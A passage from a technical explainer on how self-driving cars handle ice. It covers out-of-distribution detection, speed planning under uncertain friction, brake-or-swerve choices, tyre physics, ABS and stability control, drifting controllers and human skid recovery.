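The expert may also be wrong. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on a standard simulator test, and near-collisions were far more common in its driving than in its training data. They then checked what a commonly used expert program advised in the moments before a crash. Following that advice would still have led to a collision in about 30% of cases, partly because the program usually just braked along its planned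 route, even when it was too late to stop.

Researchers built an expert driving program that also considers steering around the obstacle, and that takes over shortly before a crash becomes unavoidable. Training on its examples raised SimLingo's success rate on the unfamiliar *Fail2Drive* routes from 55% to 66%, which closed almost half the gap to its original 79% on the matching familiar routes. However, the expert calculates the last safe moment with a vehicle model that leaves out tyre slip, and on ice that moment would come much earlier.

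### Can a system flag what it has not seen?

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlike a model's training data. The simplest method flags an input when the highest softmax probability is low, so it fails when the network is confident and wrong. Another method uses an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, because they were trained to fit the same data, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. However, the car has to run all of them.

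A third method compares the network's internal features with those from training. If f is the list of features for a new input, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the features for a known class, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by

d² = (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)

A large distance from every known class suggests something new. Reconstruction methods instead use the network's labels to draw a new picture of the scene and compare it with the original. If the network labels a sofa as road, the new picture shows road where the original shows a sofa.

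*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public test for detecting unusual objects in road images. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones. VL-Anomaly, the paper's own method, also measures how well the image matches text descriptions of the known classes.

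| Method | Unusual-object images | Road-obstacle images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.0% | 16.6% |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | 87.0% | 13.1% |
| Reconstruction (SynBoost) | 61.9% | 3.2% |
| VL-Anomaly | 3.5% | 0.6% |

This is a big improvement, but the comparison overstates the new method's advantage because He and colleagues also trained it on "unknown" objects taken from a large collection of everyday photographs. Some of the objects in the test may therefore have been fairly familiar, and by Schmidt and colleagues' definition those are no longer corner cases.

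Lidar results are worse. On a test called Spotting the Unexpected, one lidar network had a false-positive rate of 69% with a method based on its highest raw score and 37% with an ensemble. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reduced the rate to 10.6% by combining lidar with eight cameras, but it still flagged 20.55 million ordinary points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan. Only about one flagged point in 250 belonged to a real hazard, because hazards are so rare in the data.

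### How many false alarms an hour?

Rates per point can't be converted directly into numbers of alarms, because software would group neighbouring points before the car reacted. Schmidt and colleagues give rates for whole images, which are easier to convert. Their best results came from comparing each image's internal features with those of the training images. One such detector had a false-positive rate of 0.33% on the collection of bad-weather and night images. As the measure is usually defined, this means the detector flags 0.33% of ordinary images when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

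A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.33% means about 119 false alarms an hour, or one every 30 seconds. (Some researchers define the rate the other way round and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, which would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour.) The rate was 4.5% for images with artificial rain and 64% for images with artificial fog. Much of the high rate for fog came from light fog, which is hard to detect but only slightly reduced the networks' accuracy.

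Even the 0.33% rate may overstate how well the detector recognises bad weather. The bad-weather images came from a different collection than the training images, so the detector may have been responding partly to a different camera or city. It was almost as good at flagging an ordinary driving dataset from another source, with a rate of 0.59%.

A car could wait for three flagged images in a row before reacting, which takes an extra 0.2 seconds, or 5 m at 90 km/h. This would practically eliminate false alarms only if errors in successive images were independent, and a puddle that confuses the detector in one image will probably confuse it in the next. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as a trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. Those two figures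 would be more useful to an operator than a rate per pixel.

Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, and some familiar ones are dangerous. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore trained a small network to predict whether a planner's path would lead to a collision. In simulated emergencies, braking to a standstill whenever this network raised an alarm cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But about half of the simulated samples were dangerous, so the test gave little opportunity for false alarms. With a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 95% of the alarms were correct in the simulator, but only 47% to 63% were correct on real recordings, depending on the planner.

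### Choosing a speed when the grip is uncertain

An alarm still leaves the planner to decide how fast to go. Suppose that a car has 60 m of clear road ahead and must be able to stop within it. The evidence supports a 95% belief in asphalt with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7 and a 5% belief in ice with a μ of 0.1. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which the car can stop in a distance s is

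v = √(2μgs)

This is about 103 km/h on the asphalt and 39 km/h on the ice.

If the planner uses the average friction, 0.67, it will drive at 101 km/h. That is only slightly slower than if it ignored ice, and if the road is icy and blocked, the car will hit the obstacle at 93 km/h. If the planner assumes the worst case, it will drive at 39 km/h. The third option is to set a fixed limit on the chance that the car will be unable to stop.

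| Rule | Speed | Impact speed on ice | Time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average friction | 101 km/h | 93 km/h | 36 s |
| Worst case | 39 km/h | No impact | 92 s |
| At most a 10% chance of not stopping | 103 km/h | 96 km/h | 35 s |
| At most a 1% chance of not stopping | 39 km/h | No impact | 92 s |

Any fixed limit below 5% gives the worst-case speed, and any limit above 5% lets the car ignore the ice altogether. The limit also doesn't account for how hard the car would hit. On ice, a car travelling at 40 km/h would hit at about 9 km/h, but one travelling at 50 km/h would hit at 31 km/h.

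Averaging the costs makes more sense than averaging the friction. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, driving at 39 km/h instead of 101 km/h costs about 31 cents per kilometre in lost time. If a crash at 93 km/h costs $5 million, slowing down is worthwhile when stops that need the full 60 m occur more than once every 800,000 km, which seems very likely on a winter road. With ten other cars stuck behind, the threshold becomes about once every 72,000 km. The slow car also creates a hazard for drivers behind it. A driver who approaches at 90 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 36 m to slow to 39 km/h on asphalt, and 123 m on ice.

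A planner trained by imitation doesn't make this calculation unless its developers add it. Suppose 95% of the recorded drivers on similar-looking roads drove at 90 km/h, and the 5% who suspected ice drove at 40 km/h. Zhong and colleagues describe a common training method that minimises the absolute difference between the planner's prediction and the recording. The best single prediction is then the median, 90 km/h, so the cautious drivers have no effect on it.

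Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) argue in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* that the probability of ice may be too uncertain to use for averaging over possible road conditions. Their controller computes two paths at every step, one for the expected road and one for a particular emergency, and requires both to begin with the same steering command. The car follows the normal path as closely as it can while keeping the emergency path possible.

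A test of this approach used an automated Volkswagen GTI turning left at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The expected surface was snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, where the tightest possible turn at that speed has a radius of about 10 m. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the minimum radius is about 25 m. An ordinary controller followed the centre of the lane onto polished ice, lost control and slid out of the lane. The new controller swung wide and turned in early to make the curve gentler, and the car went only 20 cm over the lane edge. Computing both paths took 11 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.5 for one.

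The result is impressive, but the controller could only steer, at a speed the researchers had set beforehand. They concede that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. On a straight road with 60 m of clear view, the emergency path is a stop on ice, so contingency planning would also limit the car to 39 km/h. It has an advantage over general worst-case planning because it covers only the emergencies engineers choose to include, but this means they have to think of including ice.

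### Brake, swerve or strike?

Suppose a deer runs into the lane and stops 40 m ahead of a car doing 90 km/h, again with a μ of 0.7. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to respond, the car has 27.5 m left to brake. With full braking, it hits the deer at about 57 km/h.

Swerving takes less room. To move sideways by a distance y and finish parallel to the lane, a car that uses all its grip for steering needs a forward distance of about

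2v√(y/μg)

Swerving 2 m to the side takes 27 m of road, so the car could just avoid the deer. Swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so above about 53 km/h on this road, swerving 2 m takes less room than stopping.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the tyres reach their full sideways force instantly. The car has only 85 cm to spare on each side of its lane, so it ends up more than a metre over the line. If it hits an oncoming car travelling at 90 km/h, both may lose all their speed in the crash, whereas hitting a 70 kg deer at 57 km/h slows a 1,500 kg car by only about 2.5 km/h. Braking in the lane and hitting the deer is usually much safer for the people in the car. Hitting a moose is more dangerous because its heavy body is high enough to come through the windscreen.

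Uncertain grip is another reason not to swerve. On ice, the same manoeuvre needs 71 m, so a car that tries it within 27 m slides, possibly into the other lane. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the deer at about 86 km/h but probably stays in its lane.

Braking as hard as possible can also be wrong. If a driver is following 25 m behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react, full braking leads to a rear-end crash at a relative speed of about 37 km/h, even if that driver then brakes just as hard. If the self-driving car brakes at only 4 m/s², the driver behind can avoid the crash, but the car hits the deer at 72 km/h instead of 57 km/h. The car's rear sensors can measure the gap, so the planner could choose between these outcomes. Full braking is clearly better if the animal is a moose and probably worse if it is a cat. How much risk to the driver behind is acceptable to save a dog is a moral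 question, and a planner that weighs these risks has an answer built into it, even if its developers never discussed the question.

The expert program in *RoG-DAgger* considers steering to avoid a collision only when it predicts one that calls for braking. It rejects any path that leaves the permitted lanes and checks the rest for collisions with other road users. On an icy road, it would also need to check that the tyres can follow the path.

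### Does slowing down always solve the problem?

A natural objection to all this planning is that a car in doubt should simply slow down. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, makes any crash milder and gives slow software more time. It would have helped in most of the examples here.

But the car has to slow down before it reaches the hazard, because on ice it needs about 260 m of full braking to slow from 90 to 39 km/h. If the ice looks like a wet road, the image contains no sign that the car should brake earlier. If the car slowed for every alarm of the kind described above, it would slow down about every 30 seconds.

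A slow car can still make the wrong decision. In *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo reduced its planned speed behind pedestrians walking in the lane but failed to identify them, and eventually hit them. Driving slowly also doesn't help a car that fails to recognise floodwater and keeps going. On an icy hill steeper than 10%, even a parked car will slide if the friction coefficient (μ) is 0.1.

Slowing down works best when the car has good reason to suspect a hazard beforehand. In the earlier example of an ice detector, 5% of road segments were below freezing, and a tenth of those had recently been wet. If a car drove at 39 km/h on the freezing, recently wet segments and at 101 km/h everywhere else, its travel time over the year would rise by less than 1%. But on a cold, wet night, a trip could take two and a half times as long, and passengers may well choose a human driver who is willing to go faster.

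## What can software do once the tyres have lost grip?

A self-driving car can slow down for ice only if it detects some sign that ice may be present, so even a cautiously programmed car will sometimes slide. Once the car is sliding, what its software can do depends on how much force the tyres still produce, and in which direction.

### How tyres reach their limit

A tyre produces a sideways force only if it points slightly away from the direction it is moving. The angle between the two is the slip angle, α. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes a force that at first rises in proportion to this angle, with a slope called the cornering stiffness. The force peaks near the friction limit, then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Braking force follows a similar curve as longitudinal slip grows.

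In the brush model, the whole tread is sliding once the slip angle satisfies

tan α = 3μN/C

where N is the load on the tyre and C is its cornering stiffness. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limit*, use this formula in their simulation of a drifting model car. If C is 12 times N, a plausible value for a car tyre, full sliding begins at about 11° on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and at 1.4° on ice (μ = 0.1). So when a car runs wide on ice, turning the front wheels further soon stops helping. The brush model keeps the force constant beyond this angle. On a real tyre the force falls, so a tyre that slips more grips less, and then slips more still.

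Braking and cornering also share the same friction. If Fx is a tyre's braking or driving force and Fy is its sideways force, then

√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μN

Engineers call this limit the friction circle. For the car as a whole, it caps the total horizontal acceleration at μg. Following a curve of radius R at speed v takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R, so the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgR)

The maximum speed through a curve with a radius of 100 m is about 101 km/h on dry asphalt, 56 km/h on packed snow (μ = 0.25) and 36 km/h on ice. At that speed, cornering uses all the grip, and even light braking makes the car slide. At 30 km/h on ice, cornering uses 0.69 m/s² of the available 0.98 m/s². Because the cornering and braking forces act at right angles, another 0.69 m/s² remains for braking. At 35 km/h, only 0.26 m/s² remains. A car that is going too fast for an icy bend therefore has to brake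 before it reaches the bend.

### Why the front or the rear slides first

Engineers often simplify a car to two wheels, one at the front and one at the back, and call the result the bicycle model. Let the front axle be a distance a ahead of the centre of mass, and the rear axle a distance b behind it. If the axles produce sideways forces F₁ and F₂, the car's yaw rate r, which is how fast it rotates seen from above, changes according to

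I·dr/dt = a·F₁ − b·F₂

where I is the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to spin the car. In a steady curve the two terms cancel.

A car understeers when its front tyres reach their limit first. It turns less than its steering angle would normally produce and runs wide, but it keeps pointing roughly where it is going. A car oversteers when its rear tyres reach their limit first. The front tyres still push the car into the curve, but the rear tyres can no longer balance that force, so the car begins to spin.

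A little throttle can cause this. On packed snow, a 1,500 kg rear-wheel-drive car taking the same 100 m curve at 50 km/h needs about 1,450 N of sideways force from each axle, and each axle can supply about 1,840 N in total. If the driver or the software accelerates at about 1 m/s², the rear tyres use 1,600 N to push the car forward and have only about 910 N left for cornering. With axles 1.35 m from the centre of mass and a typical moment of inertia of 2,500 kg·m², the car's yaw rate grows by about 17° per second every second. The car points 8° too far into the curve after one second and 33° too far after two.

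A patch of black ice on a bend can cause both kinds of skid. The front tyres reach it first, the car stops turning, and a controller that has not detected the ice steers further into the bend. When the front tyres return to asphalt, they suddenly grip at far too large an angle while the rear tyres are still on the ice.

### How anti-lock braking and stability control work

A braked wheel on ice can lock very quickly. If the wheel carries 4,000 N and has a radius of 0.3 m and a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², the icy road can turn it with a torque of at most 120 Nm. A brake torque of 400 Nm, which would give only moderate braking on a dry road, would stop the wheel turning in about a sixth of a second from 50 km/h. The friction on a locked tyre always opposes the direction of sliding, whichever way the wheel points, so the car can no longer steer.

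Anti-lock braking keeps the wheels from locking by holding slip near the level at which the tyres produce the most braking force. Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for a driverless race car in *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing*. When a wheel's slip passes a threshold, the system records the current brake pressure and holds the pressure at a fixed share of that value. If the slip is still too high, the system reduces the pressure further, then raises it again once the wheel has picked up speed.

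To calculate slip, the system needs the car's actual speed. Ordinary cars estimate this largely from how fast the same four wheels are turning, so the estimate can be too low if all of them slow down together on ice. A self-driving car can check the estimate with lidar, which Oeltjen and colleagues used to measure the speed of their model car.

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the brakes to correct the car's rotation. It first calculates the yaw rate that the steering should produce:

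r = vδ/(L + Kv²)

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the distance between the axles, and K measures how strongly the car tends to understeer in normal driving. With L at 2.7 m and K at 0.004 s²/m, a steering angle of 2° at 50 km/h should produce a yaw rate of 8° per second, which is the rate needed to follow the 100 m curve. A gyroscope measures the actual yaw rate, and ESC intervenes if it differs from the expected rate by more than a set amount.

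In the snow example, the yaw rate reaches about 16° per second after half a second, twice the intended value. ESC responds to this oversteer by braking the front wheel on the outside of the curve, and in ordinary cars it usually cuts engine power as well. If ESC uses all of that tyre's grip for braking, the drag on the outer side produces a correcting torque of about 740 Nm. The tyre also stops pushing the front of the car into the curve, which removes about another 980 Nm. The unwanted torque was only about 730 Nm, so braking more gently or for less time is enough. But the braking also reduces the sideways force at the front, so the car follows a wider path.

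In understeer, the measured yaw rate is too low. The front tyres are already sliding, so ESC brakes the rear wheel on the inside of the curve, and the drag on that side turns the car inwards.

A self-driving car can also countersteer by itself. Pitschi and colleagues built a system that reduces the steering angle by the difference between the rear and front slip angles whenever the rear angle is larger. Their car's steering responds in about 30 milliseconds and its brakes in about 150, so countersteering takes effect before braking. The system can also calculate the intended yaw rate from the planned path, which is useful because the steering angle no longer shows where the car should go once countersteering begins.

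In one simulation, Pitschi and colleagues reduced the sideways grip of the rear tyres by 20% and had the car drive close to its limits. The car spun in the first turn without stability control and in the last turn with countersteering alone, but it finished the lap with electronic stability control (ESC). The real car drove for about 40 hours on the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi without a spin. However, its ESC doesn't respond to understeer, because the researchers consider it less critical and assume the ordinary controller can deal with it. That is sensible on a warm racetrack, but on an icy bend understeer may be what takes the car off the road.

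### What stability control prevents, and what it can't

Electronic stability control has saved many lives in cars with human drivers. In 2014, NHTSA estimated that it was 37.8% effective at preventing deaths among passenger-car occupants. The U.S. Department of Transportation puts the figure for light trucks and vans at 55.9%.

An official American evaluation from 2011 counted fatal crashes of every kind and found smaller reductions, of 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks and vans. For cars, the reduction was 56% in fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 47% in fatal collisions with fixed objects, both of which often follow a skid. Across all police-reported crashes, the reduction for cars was only 5%, which was not statistically significant. You would expect this pattern from a system that prevents skids, since most minor crashes don't involve one.

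ESC moves force from one tyre to another, but it cannot raise the total above what friction allows. If a car enters the 100 m curve at 60 km/h and finds ice, it needs a sideways acceleration of 2.8 m/s² and can get at most 1.0 m/s². The tightest path it can follow has a radius of about 280 m. Starting from the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane, a 1.8 m wide car crosses the edge after 16 m, or about one second. Better software can't prevent this, but it can keep the car pointing forwards, so that the front of the car and its airbags take the impact, and choose whether to use the grip to turn or to slow down.

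### Cars that drift on purpose

Ilie and colleagues argue that suppressing a skid as it begins is a different problem from recovering once the car is well into one. Expert drivers can recover from a deep skid by drifting, holding the car at a large angle to its direction of travel while the rear tyres slide. More throttle uses up the rear tyres' sideways grip and turns the car further into the curve. Countersteering reduces the sideways force at the front and turns the car back. With the right combination of throttle and steering, the car can keep drifting round a circle.

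But the balance is unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. A small error grows unless the controller corrects it many times a second, which is harder when the engine or steering responds slowly.

MARTY, an electric DeLorean from Stanford University, was drifting by itself in 2015, according to *Watch Toyota showing off self-driving drift car*. Its rear wheels had independent motors that responded almost instantly. In *Drifting in the Future*, Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026) adapted MARTY's control method to a production Mercedes-AMG with a petrol engine. The engine took about 280 milliseconds to respond to commands, and the steering took about 140. In simulation, the original method failed when delays exceeded 95 milliseconds. They solved this by predicting the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead and choosing commands for that moment.

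Using a modified Toyota Supra, Djeumou, Goh and colleagues replaced the usual tyre formula with a small neural network that learns the force curve from driving data (*Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, 2023). *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) cites an early example from 2019, in which Spielberg used neural networks to approximate a car's whole motion. The 2023 network has to follow some basic physics, such as a force that rises to a peak and then falls.

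| Car | Surface | Speed | Distance from the planned path | What the controller had beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's MARTY | μ of at least 0.66 | 39–50 km/h | 1.4 m at most | The path and a fixed value for friction |
| Toyota Supra | Test track | Up to 72 km/h | 0.27–0.40 m (root mean square) | The path and a tyre model from earlier driving |
| Mercedes-AMG GT 63 S | Wet, damp and dry asphalt, μ of at least 0.74 | 45–52 km/h | 1.1 m at most | The path, the drift angle and a fixed value for friction |

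The minimum values of μ in the table are calculated from the lowest speeds and the radii of the circles, 18 m for MARTY and 22 m for the Mercedes. A car driving round a circle of 22 m radius at 45 km/h needs more than seven times the sideways force that ice can provide. On ice, it would leave that circle above about 17 km/h. The tyres were therefore sliding on surfaces that still had plenty of grip.

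All three controllers also had the route in advance. This is typical, as automated drift controllers commonly follow a prescribed path, drift angle or steady drift, according to *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The controller in that paper was free to drift or not as it learned to drive faster laps. With the friction coefficient μ at 0.6, it began to drift on the eleventh lap, while at values from 0.8 to 1.2 it never did. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the change from gripping to sliding is gradual as long as outside conditions vary smoothly, but at the edge of an ice patch friction changes abruptly.

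Even a change of tyres can make a controller less accurate. After Djeumou and colleagues fitted a different brand to the rear of the Supra, the average error with the old tyre formula grew from 1.77 to 2.02 m, and the safety driver ended the run because it felt unsafe. With the neural network, the error was 0.27 m, but only after a person had driven the car for three minutes, both with grip and while drifting, to collect new data. A car that meets black ice on a bend has about a second, which is too short to collect data this way.

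More recent work needs less preparation. Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Drift Them All*, trained one model on data from many drives and had it adapt to the car and road using measurements made while driving. The same model could drift both a Supra and a Lexus LC 500, with different tyres and in varying road conditions. This is probably the most promising result here for a car on an unfamiliar surface. However, the model can adapt only once the tyres are on that surface, because it needs measurements of how the car responds.

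Toyota Research Institute (2024) and Stanford have also made two Supras drift side by side, at times within inches of each other. Each car recalculated its plan up to 50 times a second. The two shared their planned paths over a wireless link, which a driverless taxi can't count on oncoming traffic to do. Chris Gerdes, who co-directs Stanford's automotive research centre, said that the physics of drifting resembles what happens on snow or ice, and that the project had already led to new ways of controlling automated cars on ice. The Volkswagen GTI that kept an emergency path open did corner on real ice, but slowly, and its engineers had prepared it for that specific emergency.

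Drifting also makes a car take up more of the road's width. At the 34° angle that the Mercedes held, a car 5 m long and 1.9 m wide occupies a strip about 4.4 m wide, which is more than a normal lane. This matters little on an empty skidpad, but on a two-lane road a controller should use a large drift angle only if the car is already sideways, and should straighten the car as soon as it can.

### Can a learned controller recover from a skid?

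Toyota's *Test Car Drifts Autonomously on a Closed Course* (2022) lists black ice among the hazards that automated drifting might help a car survive. But a skid on black ice is unplanned, and the software may have to start correcting it from almost any angle and rate of spin.

Ilie and colleagues tested whether software can recover a car from a skid. They first trained a neural network in simulation to race a one-tenth-scale model car, rewarding it for progress along the track and penalising it for leaving the track. The network learned to drift on its own, and the researchers then rewarded it for returning a skidding car to stable driving along a straight lane as quickly as possible. They tested it from 294 starting combinations of speed, heading, sideways motion and spin, including some so extreme that no controller could recover.

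The network recovered from 109 of them. A simple controller that steered back towards the path recovered from 38, and a more advanced one that planned ahead with a simplified tyre model recovered from about 43. Training the network on recovery alone gave worse results than training it to race first, which suggests that it learned something general about sliding tyres from driving at the limit of grip. The improvement also carried over to a physical model car. Across 179 runs, the network did better than the simple controller from each of three starting conditions. From the hardest one, the network recovered half of the time and the simple controller never did.

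The comparison somewhat favours the network because the simple controller could only steer and kept its target speed at the car's initial speed, even when slowing down would have helped. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have beaten the best controllers that can drift.

The simulated lane was also 2.2 m wide, which for a one-tenth-scale car corresponds to 22 m, or about six ordinary lanes. The network received the car's exact motion and position from the simulator. When the researchers prepared it for the physical car, they varied the tyres' properties in training by at most 15%, whereas friction changes by a factor of eight between dry asphalt and ice.

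A real lane sets a stricter limit, which applies to any controller. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane at 50 km/h, on a straight road, and a skid has turned its direction of travel away from that of the lane by an angle θ. It is moving sideways at v·sin θ and has 85 cm to spare. Even if it uses all its grip to stop the sideways motion, it stays in the lane only if

(v·sin θ)² ≤ 2μg × 0.85 m

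This allows the car's direction of travel to be off course by about 15° on dry asphalt and about 5° on ice. The car's heading can be further off than that, because a car can spin while it continues along the lane. A skilled controller can help most here, by straightening the car before the tyres regain grip and pull it off the road. But once the car is moving more than about 5° off course on ice, no steering technique will keep it in its lane.

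*High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned controller for much higher speeds, 80 to 128 km/h, but it followed reference paths rather than recovering from arbitrary skids. Werner and colleagues add that most published results for learned drift controllers still come only from simulation. For now, the evidence for recovery on ordinary roads comes mainly from ESC, which acts early in a skid.

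### Why a planner may ask for a path the tyres can't follow

In the icy 100 m curve, entering at 35 km/h instead of 60 would have helped more than any recovery technique. The planner chooses the entry speed, but its model of the car may leave out friction, as the unicycle model in Alpamayo 1 does.

A common alternative is the kinematic bicycle model. Oeltjen and colleagues use it to calculate how a car should move when its tyres aren't slipping. With b and L as before, the yaw rate is

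r = (v/b)·sin β, where tan β = (b/L)·tan δ

Here β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. In this model, β depends only on the steering. Neither equation contains μ, so a car in this model can take any curve at any speed. In the example of the icy curve at 60 km/h, the modelled car would stay in the middle of its lane, while the real car would be about 3.6 m further out after two seconds.

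The simplification is reasonable for everyday driving. A car that corners gently on dry asphalt has small slip angles, and a lower-level controller can correct the remaining errors. On ice, the same controller detects that the car is drifting away from the path and steers more, but the extra steering no longer has any effect.

Engineers could add friction to a planner quite cheaply. If a planned path gives the acceleration A and the curvature k at each point, the tyres can follow it only if

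√(A² + (v²k)²) ≤ μg

Alpamayo's paths have 64 points each, so a computer could check a whole path in well under a millisecond. If a path fails, the planner can try again at a lower speed. But the check depends on μ for the road ahead, which is difficult to know. A planner that wrongly assumes dry asphalt will approve the icy curve at 60 km/h.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) shows how much information about the surface can help, by comparing controllers on snow with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2. Two controllers that used no such information each completed only 6 of 18 runs. On every route, they succeeded at the lowest speed and left the lane in a curve at every higher speed. A third controller, given snow as the surface type, lowered its value of μ, slowed before each curve and completed all 18 runs at an average speed of 44 km/h. This controller had no special ability to drift, but it was given the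 correct surface, which a car on black ice would have to identify itself.

The failed runs also make the average distance from the lane centre misleading. The two controllers without the information crashed, yet their average was smaller, about 5 cm compared with 20 cm, because the measurement stopped when they left the lane.

If a training simulator leaves out tyre slip, a planner that takes an icy bend too fast receives no penalty, so nothing in its training teaches it to slow down. A network that learns from an expert program that doesn't model tyre slip, as in *RoG-DAgger*, has the same problem.

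Realistic tyres don't seem to take much computing power to simulate. Ilie and colleagues used a car model with 53 parameters, including separate wheel speeds and tyres that share their grip between braking and cornering. They ran 64 copies in parallel, and racing practice took 120 million steps of a hundredth of a second each, or about two weeks of simulated driving. They simulated only one car and generated no camera images, so a full traffic simulator would need far more computing power, but the tyres would account for little of it. Choosing realistic values for ice, slush and worn tyres is probably harder, because engineers have to measure them on real roads.

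### What companies say about practice on ice

Waymo says it uses closed-course tests to teach its system how to respond when the car loses traction on ice, and continues this training in simulation all year. It doesn't say how fast the cars were going in the tests, how often they stayed in their lane, or how its simulator models sliding tyres.

Toyota Research Institute's *Driver/Vehicle Performance & Safety* describes technology that gives ordinary drivers the skills of an expert when a car slides on ice, without replacing them. Such a system could be useful sooner than a driverless one, because it only has to do better than the driver and ESC would have done together.

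A company with a frozen test track could show fairly easily how much its software improves on ordinary ESC. It could send the same car over the same hidden patches of ice at several speeds, both with ordinary ESC and with its full system, and report how often each version stayed in a lane of normal width. The patches should lie on bends as well as straights, and the software should have no advance information about their locations.

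## How well do human drivers recover from skids?

Some drivers can feel a skid begin and steer out of it, as people who distrust self-driving cars in winter often say. But most people skid too rarely to get much practice, and they have perhaps a second to make a correction that goes against instinct. In experiments a large minority fail to recover, and training courses have done surprisingly little to help. Slowing down before the ice is probably the more useful skill.

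### What a driver feels when the tyres slide

Drivers sense a skid in several ways at about the same time. The balance organs in the inner ear detect the car's rotation, and the driver's body shifts in the seat as the sideways acceleration changes. The driver also sees the road slide across the windscreen. On a straight road, the scene seems to spread out from the point the car is moving towards, normally dead ahead. If the car points 10° away from its direction of travel, that point moves 10° to one side.

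The steering wheel can give an earlier warning if the front tyres are about to slide. A tyre's sideways force normally acts slightly behind the middle of the patch that touches the road, so it twists the wheel back towards straight ahead, and the driver feels this as resistance. As the slip angle α grows, the back of the patch begins to slide and the force moves forwards. In the brush model, the twisting torque on a tyre is

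M = μNℓ·s(1 − s)³

where ℓ is half the length of the contact patch and s is tan α divided by its value when the whole tread is sliding. The torque peaks at s = 1/4, when the tyre is using only 58% of its grip, and then falls to zero. So the wheel goes light while the tyre still has some grip in reserve. On ice the torque peaks at a slip angle of about 0.4°, and at an eighth of its value on dry asphalt.

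This warning is easy to miss. Power steering hides part of it, the angle of the steering axis adds its own resistance, and the steering wheel feels much the same when the rear tyres are about to slide. Sound doesn't help much either, because tyres sliding on ice don't squeal as they do on dry asphalt.

### Why a correction can cause a second skid

KRESA's *Skid Control*, a practice exercise for bus drivers, sets out the usual drill for a rear-wheel skid. The driver enters a curve at 15 to 25 mph and the instructor starts a skid. The driver eases off the throttle at once, steers in the direction the rear is sliding, and steers back the other way as soon as the bus responds. Instructors also tell drivers to look where they want to go, since people tend to steer towards whatever they look at. If the front tyres are sliding instead, the driver eases off and straightens the wheel a little until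 the tyres grip again.

Delay makes the first correction harder. In the earlier example of a rear-wheel-drive car accelerating through a snowy bend, a driver who responds after half a second has about 2° of unwanted rotation to correct. After 1.5 seconds, the unwanted rotation is about 19°, and the car is turning 25° per second faster than the bend requires.

The driver then needs to make a large steering correction, but also has to take it off in time. When the rear tyres grip again, the front wheels are still turned to correct the skid. At 50 km/h, the formula that stability control uses gives a yaw rate of 4° per second for each degree of steering at the front wheels. Packed snow can supply enough sideways force for only about 10° per second. So if more than 2.5° of the correction is left, which is about a tenth of a turn of the steering wheel in a typical car, the tyres can't follow it,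 and the momentum of the return swing helps carry the rear out on the other side.

A rough model shows how much the timing matters. Treat the car as a pendulum that swings from one side to the other and back in a time T, and suppose the driver steers against the rotation with a delay τ. The energy that the steering removes from each swing is then proportional to

cos(2πτ/T)

If T is 2 seconds, a driver who is 0.3 seconds late still gets 59% of the benefit of an instant correction. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the steering doesn't reduce the swings, and with 0.7 seconds it makes every swing bigger. A driver who responds only to the car's angle, and not to how fast it is rotating, adds energy to the swings after even a short delay. A real skid is more complicated than a pendulum, but these effects of delay are why the driver should start straightening the wheel while the car is still coming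 back. Skilled drivers, like the controller of the drifting Mercedes, steer for where the car will be a moment later.

As anti-lock brakes spread in the United States, fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road seemed to rise, and too much steering became a national worry. One possible explanation was that panicked drivers had always turned the wheel too far, which had no effect while the wheels were locked but now took the car off the road. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues tested this on a track by surprising drivers at a junction (*Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*, 1999). The drivers braked and steered, sometimes too much, but this did not send a significant number of them off the road. Anti-lock brakes also significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement. These results are reassuring for wet roads, but ice has far less grip and leaves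 drivers much less room for error.

### How many drivers keep control?

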